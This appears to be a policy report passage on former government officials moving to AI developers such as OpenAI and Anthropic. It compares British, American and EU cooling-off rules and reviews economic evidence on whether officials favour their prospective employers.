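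Anthropic also used Harrison Fields, a deputy White House press secretary from January to August 2025, as a consultant. The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*, an openly hostile article, first dates this work to 2025 but then cites Anthropic as confirming that it began in 2024. If it began in 2024, he started before he joined the White House, and the article does not make clear whether he did any work for the company while he was there. Fields said that he was not on Anthropic's staff and did not lobby for it.

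OpenAI has recruited from both parties. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) describes hires OpenAI made to deal with a wave of state bills. Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Caulder Harvill-Childs worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives. They came to OpenAI from Amazon and Meta, so a search for people who moved straight from government to a developer would miss both.

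In November 2026 OpenAI gave Dan Driscoll, Trump's former Army secretary, a new post as senior counsellor for national security modernisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) notes that Trump had also sent him to talks with Moscow and Kyiv on ending the war in Ukraine. Driscoll was Army secretary in June 2025, when the Army commissioned OpenAI's Kevin Weil as a reserve officer. No public evidence connects Weil's commission with Driscoll's later job, but an ethics official reviewing Driscoll's move would want to know what part he played in the commission.

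### Technical jobs and government-relations jobs

Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, leads an OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, describes him as a policy operator who reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The team is to study the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs and how developers fit in with governments and society. Ball told Axios that he would concentrate on OpenAI's frontier AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

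One way to tell a technical job from a government-relations job is to ask how much of the work would remain if the person could not contact any government for a year. A safety researcher's work would hardly change, while a lobbyist would have almost nothing to do. The table covers moves with reasonably clear dates, and its last column gives a judgement on this question based on published descriptions of each role.

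| Person | Left public post | Company role announced | Time between | Would the job survive a ban on contact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | Still in government | September 2026 | None | Yes |
| Dan Driscoll, OpenAI | 2026 | November 2026 | Less than a year | In part |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | August 2025 | June 2026 | 10 months | In part |
| Rishi Sunak, Anthropic | July 2024 | October 2025 | 15 months | Mostly |
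| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic | 2021 | August 2026 | About 5 years | No |
| Chris Liddell, Anthropic | January 2021 | February 2026 | 5 years | Yes |
| George Osborne, OpenAI | July 2016 | December 2025 | More than 9 years | No |

Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, is the one of the seven whose job is most clearly government relations. As Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, he manages its relationships with the US government and the other countries where it is expanding. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* also reports that in 2025 he co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California AI safety law. The law covers Anthropic, which had endorsed it. He was not a state official when he did the study, so rules for departing officials would not have applied to it.

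Some former officials do analysis or security work for developers rather than model testing or lobbying. James Baker ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, for ten years. He joined Anthropic in May 2026 to lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China (Defense One, *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic*, 2026). Developers also recruit from the intelligence agencies to protect themselves from foreign spies (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). A former intelligence officer who helps prevent the theft of a model probably benefits the public as well as the company that pays for the work.

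Time away from government matters more for some of these jobs than for others. After five years away, Liddell probably knows little about current policy, but he will still understand how a White House reaches a decision. A tester who left five years ago would have little to offer beyond general skill.

### The count of former Biden officials

These cases drew public attention because the people or their new jobs were prominent, so they cannot show how common such moves are. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) is an attempt at a more systematic record. By 10 August it had listed more than 100 senior Biden administration staff who had gone to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

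The project, a watchdog that campaigns against corporate influence in government, searched for former officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. It judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. It included companies for which AI is central, but interpreted this broadly enough to cover chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and firms that invest in AI start-ups. Many of the people it lists may therefore never work on anything related to frontier models.

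The tracker covers only people who served under Biden. The project says it chose them because they are likely to hold power in a future Democratic administration, and it treats Trump's closeness to AI company owners as a separate matter. The tracker therefore excludes Ball, Liddell and Driscoll, and its data cannot support comparisons between the two parties or claims that developers prefer Democrats.

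It also cannot give a rate, because it does not count the officials who went elsewhere. The US government has about 4,000 posts for political appointees. If 100 senior people had gone to AI companies, the rate would be 2.5% if 4,000 had left in total, but 10% if only 1,000 had. Even a reliable percentage would mean little without similar figures for banks, law firms and drug companies, which have hired former officials for decades.

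The count could be too low because a hand search misses people with no public biography, or too high because the broad definition of an AI company includes people whom a narrower one would leave out. A better study would start with everyone who left a set of government offices in a given year and record where each person worked two years later. It could then compare officials who had dealt with AI developers while in office to colleagues who had not.

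### Why officials leave

Many of these officials had little choice about leaving government, even if they chose where to go next. Political appointees usually lose their posts when the presidency changes party, and Kelly left about two weeks after Trump's second inauguration. The administration temporarily closed Baker's office in 2025, and Driscoll resigned after months of tension with Pete Hegseth. The Revolving Door Project accepts that cuts to the civil service may have pushed out officials who had planned to stay. It replies that AI companies are not the only employers, and that choosing to help them gain political power is revealing. That criticism seems fair for someone who becomes a lobbyist, but less fair for a specialist in testing frontier models, since most employers who need that skill are developers or small non-profits.

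Outsiders should also interpret an unexpected departure differently, because an official who expected to stay in government had less reason to please a future employer while in office. She still takes the same knowledge with her.

Disputes inside government can also drive officials out. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, planned to leave. His boss, Sean Cairncross, was then in a dispute with Scott Bessent over how the administration should respond to AI. The article does not say the dispute caused Lind's departure, but it warns that losing him would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

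Few people mention pay when they announce a new job. The pay gap between AI developers and government is widest for top researchers, but policy specialists and advisers probably also earn more at a developer. Money cannot explain every case, since Sunak said he would give his earnings from Anthropic and Microsoft to a charity he founded with his wife.

Some officials believe that companies now make the decisions that matter. Ball told Axios that the frontier lab is "a new kind of institution". Christiano said that rapid progress had made the work of OpenAI's safety committee more important and more difficult than ever. Their argument has some merit, because a government institute that can only advise has less control over a release than a company committee that can delay one, though people taking a new job naturally explain it in the most flattering way. Irving draws the opposite conclusion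 from similar experience, writing that governments still have a critical role and that he has seen technical research inform important policy choices.

### Why developers hire them

Critics say developers are buying influence. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, calls the revolving door one of the industry's tools for getting what it wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". When Ball moved to OpenAI, Axios made the point more mildly, writing that the company had gained "someone who knows government on their side".

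When describing these appointments, the companies emphasise judgement and understanding. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that Liddell had a record of helping organisations get technology, public service and governance right "when the stakes are highest". OpenAI said that Driscoll would help its teams understand what national security organisations need. When it set up a council of national security and policy figures from both parties, Anthropic (2025) said the members would help it support the United States and allied democracies in keeping a technological lead.

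These accounts overlap more than either side admits. A spokesperson presented Cuéllar as a consensus builder, and his task is to find common ground with an administration that had blacklisted his employer. A critic would call that lobbying, and the company has been open about it. In October 2026 Anthropic was also recruiting for a "presidential engagement" programme to advise candidates before the 2028 election. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company wants serious candidates in both parties to understand the technology and "the case for governing it well". Making the case for a particular way of governing the technology is advocacy, though explaining the technology itself may be a public service.

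Hiring people with government contacts is part of a larger lobbying effort. Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending rose from $180,000 in early 2024 to $1.1 million by the end of 2025, according to The Daily Beast. At that rate it would spend $4.4 million a year, which is small compared with what developers pay their leading researchers.

Anthropic's spending and Liddell's arrival on its board in February 2026 did not prevent the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, Trump's order that federal agencies stop using its models, or the export order in June. The company might have fared worse without its well-connected recruits, and they may have helped to reopen talks in April. But a developer in open conflict with an administration evidently cannot rely on former officials to protect it. Contacts may help more when the government already likes a company, though it would then be harder to tell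 whether they had made a difference.

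## Cooling-off rules in force and proposed

A cooling-off period bars a former official from certain jobs, contacts or activities for a fixed time. British rules attach conditions to each new job. American law lets former officials take almost any job but makes some kinds of contact with the government a crime. The European Commission can forbid a job outright. All three systems are older than the government AI bodies and were written mainly to address lobbying and government contracts.

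### From application to published advice in Britain

The British government examines the next jobs of senior officials more closely than those of junior ones. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) require permanent secretaries and directors general to apply before taking any new job within two years of leaving. The rules also cover other senior civil servants for two years and more junior staff normally for one, but these groups need to apply only if they meet one of seven triggers. One is having made decisions that affected the new employer during the last two years of service. Another is having seen commercially sensitive information about the employer's competitors at any time, which would apply to almost anyone who tests models from several developers.

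The applicant describes the new job and her past dealings with the employer before she accepts the offer. Unpaid, academic and journalistic work goes on a short form, and nearly everything else on a longer one. Work still counts as paid if the applicant intends to give the pay to charity. For the longer form, her former department checks her account and adds its own view.

Applications from the top grades then go to the Civil Service Commission, an independent body that also oversees civil service recruitment. It can ask for more information, and it sends the applicant a provisional recommendation for comment. The prime minister makes the final decision, except for former special advisers (political staff appointed by ministers), whose cases a permanent secretary decides. The Commission informs the employer and publishes its advice once the job begins or becomes public. It aims to handle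 short forms in seven working days and longer ones in 14, according to its *Application process for senior civil servants and special advisers*.

The department decides by itself for everyone below director general. It publishes a summary of its advice to senior civil servants and nothing about anyone more junior. UK AISI's advertised base salaries suggest that most of its testers are in the junior group. The people who know most about how the institute attacks a model therefore face the shortest restrictions and the least publicity. A department may extend the period to two years for particular posts in exceptional cases, and posts that involve testing unreleased models from competing companies would be good candidates.

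An application can end in unconditional approval, approval with conditions, a waiting period of up to two years, or advice that the job is unsuitable. Permanent secretaries and former Cabinet ministers normally wait at least three months. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which gave the advice until October 2025, rarely relaxed that minimum. Its minutes (ACOBA, 2024) record only one waiver in recent years, for a former defence chief who joined a conflict-resolution charity in 2017. If a civil servant has to wait, the department should try to find them other work and can consider paying them if there is none.

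The usual lobbying ban allows some contact with government. The Cabinet Office's guidance on the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) permits a former official to accept an invitation from government, answer a formal consultation or share published research. She may not ask for a meeting, make introductions or promote her employer's position on her own initiative. A former official working as a safety researcher at a developer could therefore attend a technical workshop at UK AISI's request, but could not call a former colleague to suggest one.

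### Who advises now, and what happens after a breach

ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025. Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and Crown servants to the Civil Service Commission, according to the official notice of *ACOBA's closure* (2025). The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* names the adviser as Sir Laurie Magnus. Under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* (2025), he aims to answer within four weeks, and former ministers must follow his advice.

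The reform also introduced a financial sanction. The Cabinet Office minister, Thomas-Symonds (2025), announced that the prime minister may ask former ministers who seriously breach the rules to repay their severance. A Cabinet minister's severance is a quarter of the annual ministerial salary, or about £17,000, which someone on a $1 million package at a developer would earn in about eight days. The prime minister can only ask for the money, and former civil servants face no equivalent request. The Commission can publish details of a breach on its website and in its annual report.

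Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last interim chair, welcomed the reforms but wrote to the Cabinet Office on her final day that reorganisation alone was unlikely to be enough, according to Civil Service World's *Reforms alone not enough warns final Acoba chair*.

Early advice under the new system is much like advice under the old one. In July 2026 the Commission considered an application from James Lyons, formerly the prime minister's director of strategic communications, to join Penta Group, a corporate advisory firm and registered lobbyist. In its letter, *Paid appointment with Penta Group* (2026), the Commission barred him from lobbying, from starting any contact with government for the firm and from advising on matters he had a material role in. Most of the conditions last until 1 September 2027, two years after he left. ACOBA's members had agreed in 2024 that applicants joining such firms must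 show how their work would stay separate from lobbying, and that the employer should confirm this in writing. The Penta letter sets out Lyons's assurance and the Cabinet Office's assessment, but no written undertaking from the firm. One case doesn't show that the Commission is more lenient, but it could easily bring back the employer's undertaking.

### The conditions on Rishi Sunak and Liam Booth-Smith

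Before it closed, ACOBA advised both Rishi Sunak and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, about Anthropic. The table compares the conditions in its *Advice Letter* (2025) to Sunak with those in its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Booth-Smith. All of them lasted two years from the day each man left office, except the condition on privileged information, which has no end date.

| Subject | Sunak, senior adviser | Booth-Smith, external affairs |
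|---|---|---|
| Privileged information | May not use or disclose it | May not use or disclose it |
| UK government decisions | No lobbying or use of government contacts | No lobbying or use of government contacts |
| Other contact with UK government for Anthropic | May not initiate it | No engagement, though government may approach him |
| UK government bids and contracts | No advice | No advice |
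| Content of the job | Only strategic, macroeconomic and geopolitical advice that does not conflict with his time as prime minister | No work on policies he had handled, or for clients he had dealt with |
| Contacts in other governments | No separate condition | No lobbying them to win business |

ACOBA limited Sunak to a defined role but gave Booth-Smith a list of prohibited activities, because their jobs differed. Sunak told ACOBA that his part-time role would resemble an internal think tank and involve no advice on specific UK policies. Booth-Smith was to work full time, and his job included finding new contacts for Anthropic across Europe. Officials and executives he had met through Downing Street could have helped with that, so ACOBA added the condition about other governments and organisations. Sunak knew more foreign leaders than Booth-Smith, his chief of staff, but the limit on his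 role probably already prevented him from approaching them for Anthropic.

The rule on Booth-Smith's contact with government is worded more strictly than Sunak's, but it differs less in practice. ACOBA explained that Booth-Smith would not break the rules if the government contacted him first. Sunak was likewise barred only from initiating contact.

ACOBA saw little risk that either job was a reward for past favours. Sunak and Booth-Smith had both attended a May 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Booth-Smith as a silent observer. The Cabinet Office found that neither had made a decision specific to Anthropic, and the company's agreement with the British government came in February 2025, after they had left. ACOBA was more cautious about information. It accepted that much of what Sunak knew had gone out of date in 14 months, but thought it hard to show that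 all of it had.

Booth-Smith left government in May 2024, and ACOBA published its letter on 24 June 2025. His two-year limits ended in May 2026, so they restricted him at Anthropic for about 11 months. Sunak left office on 5 July 2024. His appointment became public in October 2025, and his limits ended just under nine months later, in July 2026. By August 2026 neither man was subject to any time-limited condition under the Business Appointment Rules.

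Restrictions run from the date a person leaves office, so someone who waits longer to join a company is restricted there for less time. This makes more sense for information, which becomes outdated whether or not the person has a job, than for contacts, who may become more senior. But Sunak and Booth-Smith had served a Conservative government, and Labour was in power throughout their restricted period, which presumably reduced the value of their contacts more than the conditions did.

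MPs and members of the House of Lords may not lobby for pay, so Sunak and Booth-Smith may not do so as long as they sit in Parliament. A former official without a seat would not face this restriction after two years.

### The American statute

Section 207 of the US federal criminal code mostly restricts what former officials may say to the government on someone else's behalf. They may still take a new job and, in most cases, advise their new employer in private.

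The longest restriction bars a former official from ever contacting the federal government on someone else's behalf, with the intent to influence it, about a "particular matter involving specific parties" in which she took a personal and substantial part. For example, an official who negotiated the US centre's agreement to test OpenAI's models could not argue about that agreement before any federal agency, whether for OpenAI or for a competitor. The bar lasts two years for matters that she did not work on herself but that were pending under her official responsibility during her final year. This two-year limit would apply to a head of testing whose staff ran an evaluation without her.

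A general testing standard for all frontier developers would normally fall outside both restrictions, because it involves no specific parties. An official who wrote one could leave government and lobby to change it, unless she was senior enough to face a broader ban. For one year, senior officials may not contact their former department, or a designated part of it, to seek official action on any subject. This group includes most presidential appointees and anyone whose basic pay was above roughly $195,000 in 2025. Most testers' basic pay is lower. Cabinet secretaries and the most senior White House staff face a two-year ban, which also covers contact with senior appointees elsewhere in government.

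The one-year ban does not apply to a special government employee who worked fewer than 60 days in her final year. A part-time adviser can therefore have considerable influence over policy and still lobby the same department the day after she leaves.

Section 207 also has an exception for technical experts, which lets former officials give the government scientific or technological information if they follow procedures acceptable to the agency. An evaluator who joined a developer could use it to explain how a model behaved in the company's own tests. The exception is obviously useful for safety, but it is easy to apply too broadly, since an explanation of why a test is unreliable can also be an argument for ignoring its result. The US centre would be wise to accept such information in writing and keep a record of it.

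A violation can bring up to one year in prison, or up to five if it is wilful. The Justice Department can also seek a civil penalty. These sanctions are much heavier than the British ones but cover a narrower range of conduct. For example, somebody who knows which official to persuade can still brief a colleague, who then contacts that official.

President Biden's ethics pledge partly closed this gap. It extended the one-year ban on senior appointees to two years and, for the first year, barred them from materially helping others make contacts they could not make themselves. President Trump revoked the order that established the pledge on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Officials who left with the Biden administration and joined developers soon afterwards were therefore subject to the statute without those additions.

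### Would the treaty restriction cover AI talks?

One part of section 207 covers private advice. For a year after leaving government, a former official may not use certain confidential information to advise or represent anyone else about an ongoing trade or treaty negotiation. The restriction applies only if she took a personal and substantial part in the negotiation during her last year in government. The information must be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency must have designated it as covered by the restriction, and she must have known or had reason to know of the designation.

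Those conditions describe the knowledge that a developer might want from an AI negotiator, such as what the US government would accept if its first proposal failed. But the definitions exclude most of the talks so far, because a treaty must be an international agreement that requires the Senate's consent, and a trade negotiation must be one that the president has formally decided to undertake under a particular trade act.

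The US–China dialogue on AI does not appear to meet either definition, because discussing AI within existing trade consultations does not make those discussions a negotiation under the act. The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the voluntary Seoul commitments also would not have qualified, and the Seoul ministers' statement did not need a Senate vote.

A binding agreement could also fall outside the cooling-off rule if the president concluded it without asking for the Senate's consent. Presidents conclude many international agreements this way, and an agreement setting up an incident channel between two governments could be one of them. A negotiator could then leave in the middle of the talks and tell a developer which definition of a reportable incident her former colleagues were ready to concede. She would still have to protect classified information, but much of a negotiating position is confidential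 without being classified.

Only a formal AI treaty would clearly trigger the one-year restriction. Even then, governments sometimes settle the legal form of an agreement late, so a negotiator might leave before anyone has decided that the text will go to the Senate. The lifetime bar would not reliably cover the negotiators this restriction misses. American ethics regulations require officials to judge case by case whether an international agreement involves specific parties, and an agreement that affects many different economic interests is less likely to qualify. Congress could solve most of the problem by extending the one-year restriction to any negotiation with a foreign government that an agency designates in writing.

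### The rules for EU officials

Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations requires officials to notify their institution of any job, paid or unpaid, that they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may forbid it or impose conditions. If the institution gives no decision within 30 working days, the job counts as approved.

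For 12 months, the institution should in principle also forbid former senior officials to lobby its staff for a business, client or employer on matters those officials were responsible for during their last three years. Each institution publishes an annual list of the senior officials' cases it has assessed. An official who breaks the rules can face disciplinary action, which for a pensioner may include temporarily losing part of the pension.

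These powers suit the AI Office fairly well. An official who has just helped investigate a developer under the AI Act should not be able to join that company the following week, and the European Commission can stop her. But the deadline of thirty working days is a weakness. It leaves little time to work out what a tester knows about several companies' models, and an overworked personnel office could approve a difficult case by failing to answer in time.

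### An evaluator and a negotiator under each system

The table sets out the main rules side by side. Duties of confidentiality apply in addition to all of them.

| Who the rule covers | What it bars | Length | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK former ministers | Lobbying, and other work if the adviser so decides | Up to two years, with a three-month minimum wait for Cabinet members | The advice | The prime minister may request repayment of severance |
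| UK directors general and above | Lobbying, and other work if the prime minister so decides | Up to two years, with a three-month minimum wait for permanent secretaries | The advice | Publication of the breach |
| UK other senior civil servants | Whatever the department decides | Up to two years | A summary | No fixed penalty |
| UK junior civil servants | Whatever the department decides | Normally up to one year | Nothing | No fixed penalty |
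| US officials of any rank | Contact with government on specific matters they handled | Life, or two years if they only supervised | Nothing routinely | Prison or a civil penalty |
| US senior officials | Contact with their former department on any subject | One year, or two for the most senior | Nothing routinely | Prison or a civil penalty |
| US trade and treaty negotiators | Advice based on designated confidential information | One year | Nothing routinely | Prison or a civil penalty |
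| EU officials of any rank | A related job, if the institution forbids or limits it | Up to two years | Nothing routinely | Disciplinary action |
| EU senior officials | In addition, lobbying the institution on recent work | 12 months | An annual list of cases | Disciplinary action |

For example, an evaluator might want to return to a developer she used to work for after three years at an institute testing unreleased models from it and three others. In Britain she would first have to apply to her department, because she has had dealings with her new employer and has seen its competitors' confidential information. The department could make her wait or bar her from preparing models for government tests. If it thought no condition would be enough, it could find the job unsuitable. All conditions would normally end a year after she left, except the duty to protect privileged information.

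Under the Cabinet Office's guidance, her return to a former career would count in her favour. This is reasonable when the worry is that a job might be a reward, since a developer would have reason to hire a skilled researcher anyway. But it is a poor guide to the risk from what she knows, because she would be taking information about three competitors to a company she already has ties with. An AI institute should give her earlier career little weight until the models she tested are out of date.

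An American evaluator of ordinary rank could start at the developer the day after she left government. She could never argue with the government about the specific tests she had worked on, and trade-secret law would still protect competitors' information. But a test of the developer's next model would probably count as a new matter, so she could help prepare for it from the start. If she had worked at the EU's AI Office, the Commission could forbid the move for up to two years, though the public would probably never learn of the decision.

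Suppose a director in a foreign ministry leads talks on reporting AI incidents and leaves for a developer before the talks end. The British version of the rules for diplomats would restrict her for up to two years, but the usual lobbying ban would only stop her from approaching the British government, not the other governments in the talks. To cover those, her department would have to add a condition like Booth-Smith's, which applied only to lobbying to secure business. For a negotiator, the condition should also cover attempts to change the text under negotiation.

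Her American counterpart, if senior enough, could not contact the State Department on the developer's behalf for a year. She could probably speak to Commerce Department officials, and she could advise the company privately on every point in the talks. The EU could bar a senior negotiator for 12 months from lobbying her old institution, and forbid her from taking the job if it conflicted with the talks.

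On paper, the European rules deal best with both cases, because the Commission can restrict the work itself. British departments can do much the same, but they have few penalties for anyone who later breaks the restrictions. The United States has the strongest penalties, but it applies them mainly to contact with officials, which a developer can most easily avoid by sending someone else to the meeting.

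### Proposals since 2025

Britain, the United States and the EU appear to have no cooling-off rules in force specifically for officials who work on AI. The proposals that would affect these officials most are general, and the British proposals are the most developed.

In March 2026, after the scandal over Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, the government asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission to review the rules on lobbying, financial disclosure and jobs after office (Cabinet Office, *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime*). The commission reported in July. It recommended that the Cabinet Office explore sanctions for breaches, including sanctions on employers, and publish a central register of people and companies in serious breach (Allott 2026, *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*). Witnesses told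 the commission that the rules would not be legally enforceable without criminal penalties.

Sanctions on employers are a good idea in principle, because the company gains from a breach and can more easily afford a penalty. They would be awkward to apply to frontier developers, because the government could hardly punish a company by ending the voluntary testing that UK AISI relies on. Temporarily barring the company from bidding for public contracts would be more practical. A public register would not reduce the government's access, and might matter to a developer that presents itself as responsible.

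The commission also wants lobbyists to register their communications with ministers, special advisers and officials down to director level, as well as government advisers of similar rank. Officials would refuse lobbying meetings with organisations that had not registered. This could help with a weakness common to all the cooling-off rules, which is that a former official can tell a new colleague whom to call. The colleague's call would at least appear on a register. The proposal would not cover communications with most of UK AISI's testers, who rank below director.

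A separate review by the Civil Service Commission was due to finish in autumn 2026. According to *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* (Markson, 2026), it includes the first audits of how 20 departments handle applications from lower grades. The commission also opened a public consultation as part of the review. The audits could be more useful for AI than any new rule for ministers, since departments decide on evaluators' applications in private. If the audits cover the department responsible for UK AISI, they could show whether it grants applications from people going to developers, and on what terms.

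An older proposal would put the restrictions in the employment contract. The Institute for Government and the Boardman Review, which followed the Greensill lobbying affair, both recommended restrictive covenants, so that civil servants would know before they start what they may not do after they leave. A covenant could be tailored to the job. For example, a UK AISI evaluator might agree not to prepare models for government tests for six months after leaving, and UK AISI could promise to pay her during any period when she could not work. British courts enforce such terms only if they are reasonable, which favours a narrow restriction over a general ban on joining developers. But UK AISI recruits from California and some of its staff return there, and California law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job, wherever they were signed.

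In the United States, proposals for longer bans began well before the current concern about AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, first introduced in 2018, would have barred the largest companies from hiring senior officials for four years after they left government. Such a ban would prevent private advice as well as lobbying, but it would also cover jobs that pose little risk to the public, such as protecting a model from theft.

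The Revolving Door Project would restrict officials' return to government. By August 2026 Dardari had counted 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta, and argued that a future Democratic administration should not give high-level posts to people who return from AI companies, especially posts in AI policy or procurement. A president could adopt this policy without legislation. It might also discourage officials still in government from joining AI companies if they hope for a senior post in the next administration.

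However, the proposal treats lobbyists and safety researchers alike. Agencies can already manage conflicts of interest from a returning official's shares and recent employer, so an exclusion would add most when the objection is to the person's political loyalties. An exclusion is easier to justify for an official who writes AI policy or buys AI systems than for a specialist who runs tests under someone else's direction.

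### Do the restrictions work, and do they put people off?

The best evidence comes from other industries. In *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared American states that restricted utility regulators' later jobs with states that did not. Commissioners in states with restrictions were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterward, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. Both sides of the argument can use this result, because the laws seem to have changed where commissioners went but may also have changed who was willing to serve. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the laws caused either effect.

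*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that Washington lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when the senator left office. Clients were evidently paying for access to that senator. A two-year cooling-off period will therefore do most good if the former official's contacts are likely to leave their posts within two years, and little if they are permanent civil servants. The study does not show how quickly technical knowledge loses its value, which matters more for an evaluator.

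Britain's Ethics and Integrity Commission warned that legal enforcement of cooling-off rules might deter talented people from joining the public sector. ACOBA had already noted in 2024 that people were leaving government younger, and that some planned to return after working in the private sector. A restriction on their next job matters more to them than it did to officials who left to retire.

Suppose UK AISI made a tester on its top salary of £145,000 wait six months before joining a developer on a package worth $1 million a year (about £752,000). If she were unpaid during the wait, she would lose about £376,000. If the government kept paying her salary, she would lose about £303,000, and the public would spend £72,500. Most testers would lose less, and a developer that badly wanted someone could cover the loss with a joining bonus.

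That bonus would defeat the purpose of a financial penalty, but not of a waiting period, because the tester's knowledge would still be six months older, whoever had paid for the delay. A short paid wait that applied only to work on models and tests she had seen would probably discourage fewer recruits than a two-year ban on joining any developer. An institute could also tell candidates about the wait before they accepted the job and find out how many were put off.

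## Testing whether officials favour past or future employers

Cooling-off rules rest partly on the belief that officials are lenient with companies that might hire them. Economists have tested this belief on patent examiners, securities lawyers, credit-rating analysts and bank supervisors, with mixed results. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the people who evaluate AI models, so evidence about them has to come from other fields.

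### What each theory predicts

A tester who hopes to work for a developer might treat it leniently. Economists call this rent seeking, or a quid pro quo, even when nobody has made a deal.

The hope of a job at a developer could also make a government tester tougher. If developers hire testers for their skill, her best way to get hired is to find flaws that others missed. Researchers call this the human capital hypothesis. In a variant called regulatory schooling, officials favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them.

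A shared outlook or habit can bias officials even when they aren't thinking about a future job. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged that research was inconclusive on whether departing staff had weakened the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They argued that the movement of its division heads might expose the agency to cultural bias, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025).

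One way to look for a shared outlook is to check what kinds of people an agency never hires. A study of the SEC's enforcement division described in ProMarket found that none of the lawyers identified there in 2015 had left to bring traditional lawsuits on behalf of shareholders, and only five of those identified in 2019 had done such work before. An institute that recruited only from developers and AI safety non-profits might have a similar gap.

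| Source of bias | Which findings change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of a job | Those about companies that might hire her | Softer |
| Display of skill | All | Tougher |
| Shared outlook | Those about risks her field tends to overlook | Softer |
| Loyalty to a past employer | Those about that company | Softer |

### Evidence from four other fields

The largest of these studies concerns the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners often leave to join the law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) links 1,023,669 applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office sends each application to a specialised unit, which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random, so examiners could not simply pick strong applications from a favourite firm.

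Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them than for other firms, against an average grant rate of 63%. Examiners who later joined law firms were also about 4.5 points more likely to grant any firm's application, so the strictest tests compared each examiner's decisions about a future employer with the same examiner's decisions about other firms. These tests also adjusted for differences in the quality of firms' applications.

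Two further results point towards job-seeking. The same examiners were about 5 points more generous to other firms in their future employer's postal district, where they might also have hoped to work. They favoured future employers most in years when firms were hiring. The patents they granted to future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, which suggests that they had approved weaker applications.

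Tabakovic and Wollmann nevertheless warn that their results do not by themselves justify restricting examiners' later jobs. A restriction might deter good recruits, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. The results also do not imply explicit deals, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

Securities lawyers seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured the lawyers' toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

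In cases involving damages, the amounts were higher for lawyers who later joined law firms, but the other outcomes did not differ. The clearest results concerned lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount of such work, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages. They were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

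There were some signs of leniency too. A few outcomes were weaker for lawyers based in Washington who went to such specialist firms, and for those who joined specialist firms with many former SEC staff. The researchers could not see investigations that the SEC dropped without bringing charges, so their data would not show whether a lawyer had favoured a company in this way.

The researchers also tested whether past employers biased the lawyers. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, lawyers who had come from private firms got much the same results as their colleagues. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small and a defence firm is a different sort of employer from an AI developer.

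Credit-rating analysts assess how likely companies are to repay their debts, and some later work for the companies they rate. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but not those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

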